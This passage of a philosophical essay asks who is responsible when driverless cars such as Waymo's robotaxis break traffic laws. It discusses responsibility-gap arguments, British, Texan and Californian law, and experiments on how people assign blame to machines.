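Scale matters more because it makes responsibility harder to trace. The spreadsheet's mistake is in one cell, whereas a driving network has a huge number of weights, and its failure to wait for a bus may not come from any particular one. Hundreds of people may have chosen the recordings, built the simulator and approved the release. Someone can still be responsible even if they are hard to identify. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, illustrates this with the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew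 member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had fitted no lights in the captain's cabin. Several people were responsible, though it was difficult to say how much blame each deserved.

Scale can also make a company more responsible, because rare failures become predictable in a large fleet. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 stopped school buses a month and wrongly passes one in every 1,000. Nobody can predict which bus will be next, but the company should expect about ten violations a month. Matthias says in a footnote that such statistics are no guarantee against errors and so don't answer the question of responsibility. But they do show what risk the company accepted when it sent the cars out, even if not who controlled a particular error.

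### Answering for a risk

The Cambridge chapter builds its main reply on this point. In its example, a man who knows he has epilepsy decides to drive, has a seizure, and injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car when it hit her, but he is responsible because he knew the risk and took it. The chapter therefore rejects Matthias's requirement of control over events once they are under way. It holds a person responsible if they helped to cause the harm, could weigh whether to take the risk, and knew or should have known what might happen.

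According to the chapter, this standard makes the occupant the most obvious candidate for blame when a self-driving car hits someone. That may be reasonable for an owner who turns on the system, but it is implausible for a robotaxi passenger, who has as little control over the driving as someone on a bus. The company decides where the cars go and when they are safe enough to carry people.

Knowing about a risk can't be enough by itself to justify blame. Every bus company knows that its buses will eventually hurt somebody, but we blame it only if the risk was unreasonable, for example because it could have fixed worn brakes at little cost. The chapter allows for this by treating a responsible person as a candidate for blame who may not deserve any punishment.

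The school-bus cases show how an excuse can weaken over time. American cars meet school buses every day, so Waymo could hardly claim that it couldn't have foreseen the situation. But in September it might have argued that it had tested for buses with reasonable care and missed an unusual case. By late November, the Austin district had reported its 19 cases and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were running. Anyone who kept the cars running after that knew about this particular risk. A good overall crash record is relevant to whether the service should exist, but it doesn't excuse leaving a known fault unrepaired.

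According to the chapter, a gap in responsibility may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm, but this probably wouldn't be a disaster. Engineers can often prevent a repetition without anyone being blamed, and people can honour a victim in other ways, such as a funeral. This view is a little too comforting, because a funeral doesn't usually reveal whether the company had received earlier warnings.

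The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he describes responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new technologies. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument as a dilemma in which neither case leaves a gap. If we can trace the harm to people, they are responsible. If we can't, and the machine isn't a suitable target for blame either, then the demand to blame someone is mistaken.

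The second half of the dilemma is a weaker objection to Matthias than it looks. He could agree that blame would be out of place and say that this is the problem, because people used to answer for this kind of harm and now nobody does. If self-driving cars replaced accidents caused by careless drivers with accidents that were nobody's fault, a victim's family might reasonably feel that they had lost something, even if the roads were safer. Tigard's argument does show that we shouldn't blame someone who isn't at fault just to satisfy that feeling.

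*Find the Gap* agrees with Tigard that machines aren't unusual in this respect, since people often act without full knowledge or control and we still hold them responsible. But it argues that this practice needs a justification, which is that holding people responsible helps make them more responsible. A new driver who has to explain a near miss learns to watch for the next one. On this view, it makes sense to demand answers from Waymo even if nobody there could have predicted a particular failure, because the demand gives the company a reason to look harder for possible failures. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* also treats demanding answers as a way to locate responsibility.

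### Blame and software updates

If the point of holding someone responsible is to change what she does, the car itself couldn't be held responsible, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*. They are writing about government offices, which work partly because officials care about keeping their jobs and staying out of prison. They conclude that a moral agent, in the sense that matters to such institutions, must be open to dissuasion and able to understand and negotiate what others expect of it.

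Schmitz and Bryson think that taking a faulty system offline isn't punishment, even if we call it that. They reason that people can't simply switch off their dislike of prison or disgrace. Engineers can easily build a digital system that responds to penalties, but they, an operator or a hacker can just as easily make it stop responding or delete its memory of having been penalised. Schmitz and Bryson apply this argument to Floridi and Sanders's view that a machine could be accountable without being responsible, and compare the proposed penalties to swatting a fly.

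This argument improves on Sparrow's because it doesn't depend on whether machines can suffer. Even a car that felt pain would be a poor target for punishment if its owner could turn the pain off. Schmitz and Bryson also warn of what they call ethics sinks, in which people wrongly treat a machine as a moral agent and so don't notice that nobody is answering for what it does.

But openness to dissuasion isn't quite what makes an individual person responsible. Suppose a man with a week to live drives past a stopped school bus because he no longer cares about fines or his reputation. No penalty would have deterred him, but he is still to blame. Schmitz and Bryson could reply that people in general are open to dissuasion, or that someone might have persuaded this man by talking about the children. The second reply is better, but it shifts the argument from fear of penalties to the ability to respond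 to reasons. Whether a machine could have that ability is a separate question from whether someone could edit the machine.

Whether an agent can be edited also seems to be a matter of degree. If surgeons could remove a driver's fear of punishment with a quick operation, she wouldn't stop being a moral agent just because the operation was possible. Schmitz and Bryson have a strong case that no court or ministry should rely on a penalty that one line of code can cancel. They haven't shown that an editable machine could never understand that it had done wrong, and they acknowledge that part of their dispute with Floridi and Sanders is about definitions.

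In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley thinks engineers should want military robots to respond to moral considerations and human criticism, and that they will someday be able to build them. It could be appropriate to blame such a robot. No current robotaxi works this way. If one cuts off a pedestrian and she shouts at it, her shouting won't change how it treats the next person.

In Texas, a human driver who illegally passes a stopped school bus is fined at least $500 for a first offence. She can dispute the ticket, or accept that she was wrong and decide to pay more attention. The fine works through what she understands and cares about, so it may fail to change how she drives. If a self-driving car does the same, engineers can update its software, which replaces some of the numbers that control the car. The update doesn't need the car's agreement, and it goes to every car in the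 fleet, including those that never illegally passed a bus. If the new version drives worse, engineers can restore the old one.

The Austin school district's police said that 98% of people who receive one ticket for passing a stopped school bus never receive another, and concluded that human drivers were learning from their mistakes while Waymo's software wasn't. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a driver may encounter only a few stopped buses a year, while Waymo's fleet encounters them all day. Cameras also won't catch every offence, so most drivers would avoid a second ticket even if they had learned nothing from the first. A fair test would compare violations per encounter before and after each correction.

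Even a perfect update would not make amends for what the car had already done. If an operation cured a driver of recklessness, she would still owe an apology to the child she had frightened the day before, but the updated car owes nobody anything. If anyone owes the children of Austin an apology, it is the company, which can also be fined or lose its permission to operate.

### Who counts as the driver in law

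Lawmakers can decide who must answer for a driverless car without deciding whether it is a moral agent. In 2016, NHTSA told Google that it would treat the company's self-driving system as the "driver" when interpreting certain vehicle safety standards. This was a practical way to apply rules that assumed every car had a human driver, and it did not subject the software to criminal punishment. A 2017 Texas law treated an automated driving system as licensed to drive but made the system's owner the "operator" for traffic offences.

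In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides up the driver's traditional responsibilities. A company that wants approval for a self-driving car must name an authorised self-driving entity, which is responsible for how the car drives itself. If the car needs a person who can take over, that person is the "user-in-charge". While the system is driving, she is not criminally liable for how the car drives, for example if it speeds. She still has other duties, such as insurance. If the car asks her to take over and she doesn't do so in time, she loses this immunity. A vehicle with no user-in-charge needs a licensed operator to oversee its journeys.

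Under the Act, a vehicle can commit a "traffic infraction" by doing something that would be an offence if a person were in control. But the regulator penalises the companies, which may have to pay a fine, put things right or lose their authorisation. Withholding safety information is a crime, and a more serious one if somebody dies. The vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

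Most of this system is not yet in operation. The British government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. In 2025, the government brought forward the planned start of permits for small taxi-like and bus-like services to spring 2026.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn and found nobody to ticket. The department said its citation books had no box for a robot. California law already defined the operator of an autonomous vehicle with nobody in the driver's seat as whoever causes the technology to engage, but that definition didn't settle what officers should write on the ticket.

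A state law, AB 1777, which took effect on 1 July 2026, gives them an answer. When a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, an officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice carries no fine. It matters mainly because the department can use it when deciding whether to restrict or suspend the company's permit. This is closer to dissuasion than a recall is, because it threatens a permit the company wants to keep.

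The British and Californian rules both penalize a company, which fits Nyholm's view that a robotaxi acts under the supervision of the people who run it. But the rules would work equally well if he were wrong. A legislature that believed the cars were moral agents could still hold manufacturers responsible, because manufacturers can afford to pay and can fix the software. The law already makes employers pay for harm that their employees cause at work, even though those employees are moral agents.

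### How people share out blame

Psychologists have studied whom people blame by asking them about invented accidents. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues described cars with two drivers, either of which could be a person or a machine. The main driver controlled the car, and the second could override the main driver. When the second driver wrongly intervened as the main driver was about to avoid a pedestrian, participants mostly blamed the second driver, whether it was a person or a machine. When the main driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

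The Tempe crash fit this second pattern, and only the operator faced criminal charges. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with faulty automation and recommend that legislators set the standards instead. We can't infer much about robotaxis from the result, though, because it depends on having a human driver to blame.

People may be too harsh on the maker of a self-driving car when there is no negligent driver in it. In *Public perception and autonomous vehicle liability* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments, with a total of 4,092 participants, about crashes that somebody else had caused. Participants held the maker of a blameless self-driving car more liable than the maker or driver of a blameless ordinary car. The self-driving car drew their attention, so they more readily imagined how it could have avoided the crash.

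In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer examined whether people think machines can have a guilty mind. They told 513 people about a person, a company or a robot that knowingly risked causing serious harm. Ratings of wrongness, blame and knowledge of the risk were fairly similar for all three. Participants were also given the chance to say that the robot "knew" only in a figurative sense, as a satnav "thinks" you are on another road, but most didn't say so.

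People blamed the robot less when the harm happened than when it didn't, although people usually blame someone more after a bad outcome. Stuart and Kneer suggest that participants may have been reluctant to excuse the humans behind the robot. If so, their answers were partly about who should be held responsible for the damage, not only about the robot's mind.

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* presented Sparrow's story of the surrendering soldiers to people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants were quite willing to hold the weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved. Many people apparently don't find it hard to take the idea of blaming a machine seriously, though Sparrow expected readers would.

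The form of the question may exaggerate this willingness. Someone given a scale from "no blame" to "a lot of blame" may choose a number without believing that the machine is a proper target of blame. Bertram Malle and colleagues (2019), in *AI in the Sky*, also used a military story, but checked whether participants were comfortable judging the machine morally at all. When the machine was described as an artificial intelligence, 72% were. Only 51% were when it was described as an autonomous drone facing the same decision about a missile strike, though a change of name shouldn't affect whether something is a moral agent.

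People's own interests also influence their answers. Mengchen Dong and Konrad Bocian (2024) asked 1,259 people about wrongs that a human and an AI system committed together. Participants attributed more responsibility to the AI when they imagined themselves as the human than when the human was somebody else. We would expect this from Schmitz and Bryson's warning about ethics sinks.

Delegating to a machine may make people behave worse. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid participants according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When a machine reported for them and they set its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12 to 16% chose full honesty. They could cheat without telling the machine to lie, much as an executive who asks for shorter journey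 times can get more aggressive driving without asking anyone to break the law.

These experiments are good evidence about how juries and customers may react, but much weaker evidence about whether a car is a moral agent. In 1386, authorities in Falaise, Normandy, hanged a sow for killing a child. Even if everyone in the town thought she deserved it, this wouldn't show that she could have understood why killing the child was wrong.

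Some philosophers would give ordinary judgement more weight. P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that our practice of holding people responsible rests on attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and needs no further theoretical foundation. If he was right, it would matter a good deal if people came to resent cars as they resent careless drivers. But Strawson also thought we set resentment aside when we learn someone is a small child or severely deranged, so a first reaction doesn't settle the matter. Most of the experiments measure first reactions to a short story. It would be more informative to show participants how engineers changed Waymo's software after the bus violations, let them question the engineers, and then ask whether they still blamed the car.
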